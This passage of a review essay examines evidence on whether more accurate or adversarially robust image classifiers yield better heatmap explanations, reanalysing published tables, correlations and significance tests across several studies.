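Accurate networks also tend to agree on the correct label, which leaves little variation in the predictions for the heatmaps to reflect. Each network in the collection has only three layers and 4,970 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a ResNet-50. The experiment still shows that we cannot assume a link between heatmap and prediction in accurate models.

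### Seven networks, birds and Kahikatea trees

In an early study, Jia and colleagues tested the conclusion directly. They trained seven networks for 50 epochs on each of two data sets. One contains 11,788 photographs of birds in 200 categories, and a box around each bird serves as the expert mask. The other is their own set of 534 photographs, for which the network only has to decide whether a photograph contains a Kahikatea tree. Experts selected the pixels belonging to the trees.

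They applied four explanation methods to every network: Saliency (the plain gradient), BackPropagation (a variant of it), Guided Grad-CAM, and GradientShap, which averages gradients at points between a baseline image and the photograph. They measured explanation quality as the area under the ROC curve against the expert mask, averaged over the test images. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between accuracy and quality across the seven networks and concluded that it was strong.

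The table gives their correlations for all seven networks. The columns that leave out one network were recalculated from the accuracies and quality scores in their paper and do not appear there.

| Explanation method | Birds, all seven | Birds, without AlexNet | Kahikatea, all seven | Kahikatea, without DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackPropagation | 0.747 | 0.15 | 0.787 | 0.76 |
| Saliency | 0.620 | 0.13 | 0.698 | 0.54 |
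| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.563 | −0.03 | 0.738 | 0.53 |
| GradientShap | 0.516 | −0.52 | 0.669 | 0.42 |

All eight published correlations are positive, but each is based on only seven networks. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to differ significantly from zero at the usual two-sided 5% level. Only one of the Kahikatea correlations does, and none of the bird correlations do, although the one for BackPropagation comes very close.

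The bird result also depends heavily on AlexNet. Its accuracy is 49.5%, while the other six models range from 61.4% to 76.5%, and it has the lowest quality score under all four methods. Without it, the positive relationship disappears for Guided Grad-CAM and nearly disappears for Saliency and BackPropagation. The −0.52 for GradientShap means little because the six scores behind it all lie between 0.632 and 0.650.

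Excluding AlexNet would be unfair, because the hypothesis is about differences in accuracy, and removing the least accurate network removes much of the difference. But AlexNet supplies most of the evidence, so any other peculiarity of that network could explain its poor heatmaps just as well. Among the other six networks, SqueezeNet has the lowest accuracy and the second-best Guided Grad-CAM score.

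The Kahikatea correlations hold up better. They stay positive without DenseNet, the most accurate network, though with only six networks left, none reaches the 5% significance threshold of about 0.81. The accuracies also range only from 92.6% to 98.1% on 108 test images, or from 100 to 106 correct answers, so a different set of 108 photographs could easily change the order of the networks.

The heatmaps in both experiments were also fairly poor. The best average for any network and method was 0.710 on the birds and 0.631 on the trees, where chance is 0.5. VGG-11 had the best average on the trees, but on the birds it scored only 0.526 with Guided Grad-CAM and 0.522 with Saliency. Its accuracy rank was similar on both data sets (third on the trees and fourth on the birds), so something other than relative accuracy must have changed its heatmaps.

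### Following one network through training

The better evidence for the claim comes from comparing checkpoints of the same network, which avoids the problem of different architectures. Jia and colleagues recorded accuracy and explanation quality after each of the 50 epochs, and correlated the two for every combination of network, method and data set. All 56 correlations are positive. On the birds they range from 0.211 to 0.974, with a median of about 0.84, and on the trees from 0.358 to 0.801, with a median of about 0.51. The other six networks each show the same pattern, so the result does not depend on AlexNet.

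Heatmaps seem to align better with the object as these networks learn to classify, but it is less clear that accuracy is the reason. Successive epochs of one run are not independent observations, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The early epochs may also account for much of the correlation. A network that has barely begun to recognise birds probably has bad heatmaps, but we can infer little from this about whether an improvement from 75% to 77% would make them better. A harder test would correlate the changes in accuracy and alignment from one epoch to the next, instead of their levels.

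There is some evidence that heatmaps change with training time regardless of how well the network generalises. In *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues tracked heatmaps from Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) during training on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. LRP passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. They summarised each heatmap by its overall magnitude and its entropy, which is low when a few pixels hold most of the importance.

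According to the published abstract (2025), magnitude rose and entropy fell during training whether or not the model generalised well. A heatmap can therefore become more concentrated, and look more decisive, while the network is only memorising its training images. This is a reason to control for training time, but it does not explain the results on birds and trees, because a concentrated heatmap can still be in the wrong place. Terzieva and colleagues found the Grad-CAM values too volatile to give significant results, so the evidence comes mainly from LRP. Göller and colleagues, summarising the same work, add that the explanations stabilised later than accuracy. If so, stopping training as soon as accuracy levels off could leave heatmaps that have not yet settled.

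### Choosing a model by its heatmaps

If explanation quality and accuracy go together, heatmaps might help to pick an accurate model when there are few labelled images to validate it on. Jia and colleagues tried this on the Kahikatea data, with only 20% of the photographs for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing. Each training run produced 50 checkpoints, and they selected the one with the highest value of

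$$\text{score}(f) = \alpha\cdot\text{accuracy}(f) + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{explanation quality}(f)$$

on the validation images. They repeated the procedure ten times for each network and averaged the results.

Across the 50 checkpoints, explanation quality alone ($\alpha = 0$) had an average correlation with test accuracy of 0.43 to 0.60, depending on the network. Validation accuracy alone ($\alpha = 1$) had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.87, and for every network some mixture of the two correlated slightly more strongly than either alone.

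The gains in test accuracy were small. The best mixtures raised it from 81.18% to 82.06% for AlexNet and from 83.43% to 83.68% for ResNet-50, while SqueezeNet did best with accuracy alone. These comparisons use whichever $\alpha$ scored best on the test set, which favours the mixtures. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.8 for all seven networks, the average gain is about 0.27 percentage points, or one photograph in a test set of about 374. Expert masks for a tenth of the validation images were enough to improve AlexNet, so the method at least needs little expert annotation. But we would expect a modest benefit in choosing between checkpoints if both measures simply improve with training, and this benefit does not show whether the more accurate of two fully trained networks has the better heatmaps.

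### Scores other than localisation

Göller and colleagues used the checkpoint design with a much wider set of scores. They studied VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network that borrows some design choices from transformers. They trained each architecture from scratch on three separate 80-class subsets of ImageNet and took ten checkpoints from each run, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They then applied Grad-CAM and the concept-based method CRAFT to every checkpoint. The table shows how each group of scores changed as accuracy rose.

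| Score | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | No consistent trend | No consistent trend |
| Removal of top concepts, with and without retraining | Not measured | Better for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, flat for VGG-16 |
| Dependence on learned weights | No trend, values at or near zero | Worse for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, no clear trend for VGG-16 |
| Sensitivity to small perturbations | Much worse for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, slightly worse for ConvNeXt-Tiny late in training | Worse for ConvNeXt-Tiny, nearly constant for VGG-16 |
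| Simplicity | Simpler for VGG-16 and, to a lesser degree, ResNet-50; little change for ConvNeXt-Tiny | Almost no change |

Only one row that concerns faithfulness supports the accuracy hypothesis, and only for two architectures and one explanation method. Even there, a more accurate network is usually more confident, so its output can fall further when someone removes a concept. Greater simplicity is not necessarily an improvement, and stability and dependence on learned weights either worsened or did not change.

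The paper's abstract and introduction are more favorable to this view than its results section. The abstract states that sensitivity fell as ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny were trained, but the results section reports that explanations became more sensitive as accuracy increased. The introduction lists better dependence on learned weights as a benefit of further training, but the results show it getting worse for CRAFT. Perhaps the abstract confuses changes during training with differences between architectures, since ConvNeXt-Tiny had the most stable Grad-CAM heatmaps of the three architectures. The results section seems more reliable because it describes the plotted measurements. If it is correct, the study is evidence against the claim that more accurate models give more stable explanations, and mixed evidence on whether they give more faithful ones.

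The 90 checkpoints are also weaker evidence than 90 independent models would be, because they come from only nine training runs. The ten checkpoints from each run share their initial weights and training images, so if a run has an unusual trend, all ten will reflect it. For any particular architecture, there are only three independent runs.

### Retraining the same network

Training the same network repeatedly, with only random differences between runs, can remove the effect of training time as well as architecture. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) did this for networks that classify sets of items. These networks give each item an attention weight, and the weights serve as the explanation. The experiment trained each of the five best configurations for each problem 100 times and calculated the rank correlation between validation accuracy and explanation quality.

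Accuracy and explanation quality were only mildly correlated, and explanation quality varied widely even among the retrained networks with high accuracy. The result may not carry over to heatmaps over an image, which are not the same as attention weights over a set. Retrained copies of a good configuration also probably have similar accuracies, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. But someone who has several good models and wants to know which has trustworthy explanations is in the same situation, and accuracy was not much help in choosing between the networks here.

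### Larger networks and vision transformers

Most of the networks so far are convolutional and small by current standards. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) included two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention instead of convolution. ViT-B/16 has 85.5 million parameters and ViT-L/16 has 302.8 million. The other nine were ResNets and DenseNets with between 6.9 and 42.5 million parameters. All eleven models learned three two-class tasks: detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and classifying photographs of pets.

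Cedro and Chlebus trained every model with three random seeds and computed heatmaps with five methods. They scored the heatmaps for 200 test images per seed with two metrics. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of top-ranked pixels that lie inside the expert mask, counting only as many pixels as the mask contains. Dual-polarity precision, a new metric, is the average of the share of positive importance that falls inside the mask and the share of negative importance that falls outside it.

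They then compared smaller and larger models within each family, and 48 of the 90 statistical tests showed no significant difference. The largest model came first in 11, and a smaller model matched or beat it in the other 31. Even the significant differences were mostly tiny. Pretraining on a large image collection did not reliably help either. Of 60 tests, 15 favoured the pretrained model, 15 did not, and 30 showed no difference.

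This is good evidence that a bigger network does not reliably have better-localised heatmaps, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because accuracy hardly varied. On the COVID and pet images, nearly every model separated the two classes almost perfectly, with a classification ROC area of 0.98 or more. The exception was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on X-rays, which reached only 0.85 on the pet images and did not converge on them. Its relevance rank accuracy was lower than that of the ordinary DenseNet-121 under four of the five methods, as the accuracy hypothesis predicts, but by less than 0.03 each time. Half of the tests also used dual-polarity precision, which was so close to its baseline of 0.5 for the three gradient-based methods that it could hardly distinguish the models.

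The two most accurate models on the pets, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and the transformer ViT-L/16, both had a classification ROC area of 1.00 and a loss of 0.01. With Grad-CAM, the ResNet-50 reached a relevance rank accuracy of 0.458 and the transformer 0.315. Grad-CAM needs some adaptation to work on a transformer, but the ResNet-50 also scored higher with the other four methods.

The pneumothorax results are harder to interpret. The models achieved classification ROC areas of 0.77 to 0.87, so they had clearly learned something, but relevance rank accuracy was only 0.009 to 0.033. Randomly chosen pixels would score about the mask's share of the image, which averages 1.4%, so most of these heatmaps located the collapsed lung little better than chance. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may rely on cues outside the marked region, and add that with such small masks, a slight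 displacement of the heatmap can lower the score sharply. The low scores could therefore come from heatmaps that correctly show what the models use or from heatmaps that are only slightly misplaced, and overlap with a mask cannot distinguish between these cases.

Nourelahi and colleagues, who compared twelve networks on ImageNet, likewise found that accuracy did not track localisation.

### Equal predictions with different heatmaps

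If accuracy determined which evidence a network uses, networks that predict equally well should have similar heatmaps. The authenticity study by Re Depaolini and Hasson offers a test of this, although its networks predict a rating between 0 and 100, not a class. They kept the weights of six pretrained networks fixed and trained a small module on top of each to predict the average rating that 25 people gave an image. They repeated the training ten times per network with different random seeds and divisions of the 1,367 images.

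DenseNet-161 and Barlow Twins performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.62 between predicted and actual ratings. The ratings are noisy enough that no model could be expected to exceed about 0.82. Within each architecture, the Grad-CAM heatmaps from the ten repetitions agreed closely, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Between architectures, agreement was low to moderate with Grad-CAM, low with LIME, and close to zero with a method that masks small squares of the image, except for a correlation of 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

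The contrast is partly a product of the design. Because the pretrained weights never changed, ten versions of one network had the same features available and were bound to produce fairly similar heatmaps. The masking method also assigns a value to every pixel with little smoothing, so noise could account for some of the disagreement. Judgements of authenticity may also be unusually prone to disagreement, because an image can look fake for many reasons and in many places, whereas the evidence that a photograph shows a cat is usually in one place.

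Low agreement between the networks' heatmaps is a problem for the argument, even though it does not mean that the heatmaps are bad. If the networks use different cues, we can infer little from good predictions about which evidence a network relies on, which undermines premise 1. If they use the same cues, at least some of the heatmaps must be wrong, which undermines premise 2.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also compared individual images and found that those with more consistent heatmaps did not have significantly smaller prediction errors. The only hint of support for the accuracy hypothesis came from averaging the predictions of all 60 trained versions, which raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73. The combined model's heatmaps appeared to separate authentic-looking from fake-looking regions more cleanly, but the only evidence for this is two example images.

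## The view that adversarially robust models give better explanations

The gradient heatmaps of standard models tend to look like static, while those of robust models often show a recognisable outline of the object. Tsipras and colleagues called this an unexpected benefit of robustness. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues tried to explain it in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), starting with a linear classifier, for which the connection is exact.

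### Robustness and alignment in a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of the score $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the list of pixel values and $w$ the list of weights. An alteration $e$ can change the label only if it at least cancels the score, so $|w\cdot e| \ge |w\cdot x|$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $|w\cdot e| \le \|w\|\,\|e\|$. Together these give

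$$\|e\| \;\ge\; \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}.$$

An alteration that points straight along $w$, towards the boundary, reaches this minimum. The distance from the image to the decision boundary is therefore

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|,$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the weights. But $w$ is also the gradient of the score, and so it is the heatmap. The same expression then measures how far the heatmap and the image point in the same direction, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment. For an image with pixel values 3 and 4, the weights (1, 0) give a distance of 3. The weights (3, 4), which copy the image, give a distance of 5, the largest possible.

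This makes the heatmap more plausible, because the robust classifier's weights look more like the picture, but no more faithful. The gradient of a linear classifier describes it exactly whatever its weights are, so (1, 0) describes one classifier as accurately as (3, 4) describes the other.

Even in this simple setting, the connection depends on the score having no constant term. If the score is $w\cdot x + b$, the distance becomes $|w\cdot x + b|/\|w\|$, which can differ from the alignment by up to $|b|/\|w\|$. If we add a constant to every pixel value and adjust $b$ to compensate, every decision stays the same but the alignment changes.

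### What happens in a deep network

A network with ReLU units and no constant terms behaves much like the linear classifier. If someone multiplies all the pixel values by a positive number, every class score grows by the same factor, and a theorem of Euler's then says that each score equals $x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x)$, the product of the image and the gradient of the score $\Psi$. Real networks do have constant terms. Their usual heatmap also shows the gradient $g$ of the predicted class alone, while the distance to the boundary depends on $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the difference between the predicted class and its closest competitor. Etmann and colleagues allow for both complications with the bound

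$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\|\left\|\frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|}-\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}.$$

Here $\tilde\rho$ is the distance to the boundary according to a linear approximation, $\alpha$ is the alignment of the ordinary heatmap, and $\beta^\dagger$ is what the constant terms contribute to the score difference. If a network is very robust, the right-hand side has to be large, but terms other than alignment can make it large, so the bound allows a robust network to have heatmaps that look nothing like the image.

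To see what happens in practice, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of a penalty on the gradient of the loss. They also trained 16 small networks with the same kind of penalty on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The penalty makes a network more robust, but using it is not adversarial training. For each network, they used three attacks on 1,000 test images to look for the smallest alteration to each image that changed its label.

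Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Across individual images, robustness and alignment were closely correlated in an MNIST network, but there was no visible correlation in the ImageNet networks. So if we know that a network classifies a particular photograph robustly, we still know almost nothing about whether its heatmap will resemble the photograph.

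The rise in median alignment on ImageNet means only that the products of image and normalised gradient spread further from zero in both directions. Before taking the absolute value, their median was close to zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it.

Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the data sets to how linear the networks are. On ImageNet, the linear term $x\cdot g^\dagger$ grew from about 40% of the score difference to almost 100% as the penalty increased, so the networks came to resemble the toy example. On MNIST, the linear share started near 100% and fell below 50% at about the level of robustness where alignment stopped rising. This fits the theory well, though the explanation was made after the fact and the evidence comes from only one way of making networks robust.

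### How much a gradient heatmap can change

Alignment concerns what a heatmap looks like on one image. A separate argument for robust models is that their heatmaps should change less when the image changes. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026) derives a bound on this change for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. The gradient heatmap is $\phi(x) = H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. For a nearby image $x'$, write $s = w\cdot x$ and $s' = w\cdot x'$. Then

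$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\| = |H'(s')-H'(s)|\,\|w\|.$$

By the mean value theorem, the difference between the two slopes is $|H''(\xi)|\,|s'-s|$ for some $\xi$ between $s$ and $s'$. Cauchy–Schwarz again gives $|s'-s| \le \|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$, and so

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\| \;\le\; \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|.$$

The weight norm is squared because the weights both turn the change in the image into a change in the score and scale the heatmap itself. Doubling all the weights therefore allows the heatmap to change four times as much. $H''$ is the curvature of the activation function, without which the heatmap would be the same for every image.

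A similar bound holds for Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image (here a blank one) to the photograph and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. This bound has an extra term that depends on the slope of $H$, and its curvature term grows with the distance from the baseline.

Neither bound supports strong conclusions about deep networks. The ResNets in the paper's experiments use ReLU, which has no curvature except at a kink where the slope jumps, so $\sup|H''|$ is not finite for them. Their gradients change in steps as the image crosses from one linear region to another. The experiments also do not measure curvature or weight norms, so they test whether training affects stability but not the bound itself.

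A stable prediction also does not guarantee a stable gradient. Suppose an image has a single pixel $x$, and the classifier labels it "car" when the score $f(x) = 1 + 0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ is positive. The score always stays between 0.999 and 1.001, so no change to the pixel can change the label. But the derivative is $10\cos(10{,}000\,x)$, and changing the pixel value by about 0.0003 can move it from 10 to −10. Adversarial training limits how much the loss can rise within the budget, but it does not directly limit how quickly the gradient varies there. Whether robust models have more stable gradients is therefore an empirical question.

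### Standard and robust networks in matched pairs

Nourelahi and colleagues made the broadest comparison of heatmaps from standard and robust models. Their twelve networks were standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2, plus the two AdvProp versions of ResNet-50. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 21 points and raised adversarial accuracy from below 1% to between 22% and 42%.

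They ran nine explanation methods on these networks:

- The gradient-based methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP.
- The activation-map methods were Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, which reads the weight of each feature map directly from the last layer and so works for only three of the architectures.
- The perturbation-based methods were RISE, LIME (which hides random groups of neighbouring pixels), Meaningful Perturbation (which searches for the smallest blurred mask that destroys the model's confidence) and Extremal Perturbation (which combines several such masks of fixed sizes).

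Each heatmap received four scores: the pointing game, box overlap, insertion and deletion. For each architecture, the main test used 2,000 photographs that both the standard and the robust version labelled correctly. A second test used 2,000 photographs drawn at random.

The table gives the two localisation scores, in per cent, for the correctly labelled photographs. Each entry averages the published values for individual networks across the five architectures (three for CAM).

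| Method | Pointing game, standard | Pointing game, robust | Box overlap, standard | Box overlap, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 72.5 | 84.2 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.2 | 85.3 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
| SHAP | 78.6 | 85.2 | 39.3 | 45.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.2 | 85.5 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| CAM | 90.9 | 89.4 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
| RISE | 91.8 | 91.1 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| LIME | 79.5 | 76.5 | 45.9 | 45.1 |
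| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.8 | 67.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 90.8 | 88.6 | 60.6 | 57.5 |

Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that robust models localise objects better under gradient-based methods (p < 0.003) but not under activation-map or perturbation-based ones. The averages are mostly consistent with this. Robust models also scored better on deletion and worse on insertion for every family of methods (p < 0.002), but both scores closely follow a network's confidence, so neither result is much evidence about the quality of the heatmaps.

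The p-value for localisation comes from a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to outrank those in another, but the paper does not state what counts as one value. It cannot be one network, because comparing five networks with five gives a two-sided p-value of at least 0.008, even if every robust network beats every standard one. Each value is probably an average for one combination of network and gradient-based method, which gives fifteen values on each side and a p-value of about 0.003 for box overlap. But three heatmap methods applied to the same network are not three independent tests of robustness, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

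The effect of robust training varies by architecture. Averaged over the three gradient-based methods, box overlap rose from 37.8% for the standard ResNet-50 to 52.5% for the robust one, and from 38.3% to 50.8% for DenseNet-161. GoogLeNet and MobileNet gained only about 3 points, and AlexNet lost nearly 4. All five architectures improved on the pointing game, though AlexNet improved by less than a point. I therefore expect a large benefit for networks like ResNet-50, whose ordinary gradients are very noisy, and a small or uncertain one for other networks.

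RISE does not fit the stated conclusion. Its box overlap was higher on robust networks in all five architectures, by almost 12 points on average, which is more than any gradient-based method gained. Pooling it with the other perturbation-based methods, which all did slightly worse on robust models, hides this. However, Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the perturbation-based methods separately for each network, so RISE used grids of 6 by 6 or 7 by 7 cells for the standard networks but 3 by 3 or 4 by 4 for the robust ones. Coarser masks make broader heatmaps, which may fill a box better. On the random photographs, which include many that the robust networks get wrong, the robust networks' advantage with RISE disappeared (43.1% for standard networks and 42.1% for robust ones). Their advantage with the plain gradient mostly remained (37.1% for standard networks and 43.8% for robust ones).

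### Accuracy and explanation method in the same experiment

The same data give the accuracy hypothesis at most weak support, and only among robust models. Across all twelve networks, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and box overlap, averaged over eight methods (all except CAM), is −0.20. We would expect a negative value if adversarial training lowers accuracy and improves gradient heatmaps, so it makes more sense to compare networks trained the same way. Among the five standard networks the correlation is exactly 0, and without AlexNet the other four rank by box overlap in the reverse order of their accuracy. Among the five robust networks the correlation is 0.70, or 0.40 without AlexNet. With only five networks in each group, nothing short of a perfect ordering would be statistically significant.

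Nourelahi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by ranking the architectures on all four scores. ResNet-50 had the best average rank, ahead of DenseNet-161, which is more accurate.

They also ranked the explanation methods, leaving out CAM and the AdvProp networks. The table shows the averages over the other ten networks on the correctly labelled photographs.

| Method | Pointing game (%) | Box overlap (%) | Insertion | Deletion | Average rank |
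|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 85.3 | 62.3 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 2.25 |
| RISE | 91.4 | 56.7 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 2.25 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 89.7 | 59.1 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 2.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.2 | 45.0 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.5 |
| SHAP | 81.9 | 42.6 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| LIME | 78.0 | 45.5 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 4.75 |
| Plain gradient | 78.4 | 47.0 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 6 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 70.1 | 31.6 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 6.5 |

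Grad-CAM, RISE and Extremal Perturbation also took the top three places on the random photographs. Extremal Perturbation came first, but it takes about 32 seconds per image, so Nourelahi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM. The exact order means less than the gap between these three methods and the rest. For example, the deletion averages count for a quarter of the average rank but differ by at most 0.03, about as much as a single method's score typically varies between networks.

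Grad-CAM also does not lead on AlexNet, where its box overlap is only about 35% and even the plain gradient does better. On four of the other architectures, its overlap is between 66% and 71%. The plain gradient ranks sixth on box overlap on standard networks but fourth on robust ones, so the ranking of methods depends partly on how the model was trained.

### Training on both clean and adversarial images

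The two AdvProp networks, which looked like the ideal test case, have doubtful reported adversarial accuracies of 73.55% and 69.02%. Nourelahi and colleagues describe one attack for all networks, with seven steps of size 0.5 and a limit of 3 on the Euclidean size of the total change to the image. Under this attack, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 20 points of accuracy, while one AdvProp version supposedly lost less than 4. It would be surprising if a network that saw adversarial images for only part of its training were twice as robust as one trained only on such images. Nourelahi and colleagues do not check these values with a stronger attack, so it seems safer to treat the robustness of the AdvProp networks as unknown.

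The table compares the four versions of ResNet-50. The scores are averages over eight methods, again without CAM. "One step" and "five steps" refer to the number of steps in the attack that produced the adversarial training images.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean accuracy (%) | Pointing game (%) | Box overlap (%) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.15 | 80.1 | 46.1 | 0.727 | 0.108 |
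| AdvProp, one step | 77.31 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 0.778 | 0.112 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 77.01 | 78.5 | 48.1 | 0.796 | 0.121 |
| Robust | 56.25 | 84.6 | 53.3 | 0.496 | 0.057 |

The robust model has the best localisation despite its much lower accuracy, and the AdvProp models mostly fall between it and the standard model. With the plain gradient alone, box overlap is 36.5% for the standard model, 48.9% and 44.9% for the AdvProp models, and 54.1% for the robust model. The robustness hypothesis predicts this ordering if the AdvProp networks are only moderately robust. But if the reported adversarial accuracies were right, the result would count against the hypothesis, because the AdvProp networks would be the most robust without having the best heatmaps.

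The table's Grad-CAM pointing game score for the five-step AdvProp model, 58.8%, is probably wrong. The same model scores 91.1% with CAM, and the two methods give nearly identical results on almost every other network that allows both. The most likely explanation seems to be a fault in the Grad-CAM computation. Substituting the CAM value would raise the model's pointing game average from 78.5% to 82.6%, above the standard model's.

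### Sparsity, stability and faithfulness

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tested whether the heatmaps of robust models are more stable and whether they are more faithful, neither of which localisation scores can show. It used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. For each data set the researchers trained a standard model, a robust model, and a robust model with an added smoothing block. They scored the heatmaps on 1,000 test images that all three models classified correctly.

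Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Adversarial accuracy rose from 9.5% to 67.7% on Fashion-MNIST and from 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 1.6% to 12.2% on ImageNette, so the adversarially trained ImageNette model is still not very robust.

Each cell of the table gives the values for the standard model, the robust model and the robust model with smoothing, in that order.

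| Data set and method | Gini index (high is sparse) | Relative output stability (low is good) | AOPC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
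| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the heatmaps sparser in all six comparisons. It also made them change less, as measured by SSIM, when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images. But relative output stability got worse in all six, by up to 27% for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST and by less than 1% for the same method on ImageNette.

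The paper interprets this as a trade-off in which the heatmaps of robust models fluctuate even when the output hardly changes. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training, which is meant to make the logits change less, reduces the divisor in relative output stability. Suppose a standard model's heatmap changes by 0.4 and its logits by 0.2, a ratio of 2. If a robust model's heatmap changes by only 0.2 but its logits by 0.05, the ratio doubles to 4 even though the heatmap is more stable. The score also penalises sparse heatmaps for changes in near-zero importances, whereas SSIM may score them too highly because two mostly black images look alike. Publishing the changes in heatmaps and logits separately would show which of these effects matters most.

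The results for faithfulness are mixed. With the robust models, AOPC rose by 0.07 for Integrated Gradients on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and by 0.03 for the plain gradient on CIFAR-10. In the other three comparisons, it stayed the same once and fell by 0.01 twice. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance. The explanation method affected AOPC more than robustness did. For the standard CIFAR-10 model, AOPC was 0.20 with the plain gradient and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients.

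The smoothing block is meant to keep the sparsity and recover the lost output stability. It blurs each feature map slightly with a Gaussian filter, recombines the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the original maps. The researchers placed it after the first convolutional or residual block, where it helped stability most. Compared with adversarial training alone, smoothing improved relative output stability in all six rows and raised SSIM further. The 65 people who rated plain-gradient heatmaps also preferred the smoothed version. Smoothing barely changed sparsity, but it lowered clean accuracy on ImageNette by another 4 points.

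The paper's phrase "restores stability" is too strong for these numbers. In every row the smoothed model is slightly worse than the standard one, and for the plain gradient on CIFAR-10 smoothing improves the score only from 2.55 to 2.54. (Another table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would be better than the standard model.) Other filters had less consistent effects. Mean and median filters made output stability on ImageNette better than the standard model's, but with Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST they made it worse than with adversarial training alone.

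### Evaluating a heatmap by adding it to the image

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found no general advantage for robust models in faithfulness. They accept from earlier research that the heatmaps of such models look more plausible, but argue that this may be misleading. Because deletion and insertion gave them contradictory results, they designed a new score that removes no pixels. It repeatedly adds a scaled-down copy of the heatmap $a$ to the image,

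$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon\, a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1,$$

and records the model's accuracy after each step. If the heatmap has found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall quickly, so a small area under the accuracy curve is good. They divided each curve by the one for a heatmap of random noise, to give all models a common baseline.

They compared a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on images with Gaussian noise, and a Bayesian network of the same architecture, which replaces fixed weights with probability distributions. On CIFAR-10 these had accuracies of 84%, 70% and 68%. They repeated the test on three sets of medical images:

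| Data set | Standard accuracy (%) | Noise-trained accuracy (%) | Bayesian accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 85 | 86 | 76 |
| DermaMNIST | 73 | 73 | 72 |
| BloodMNIST | 92 | 93 | 84 |

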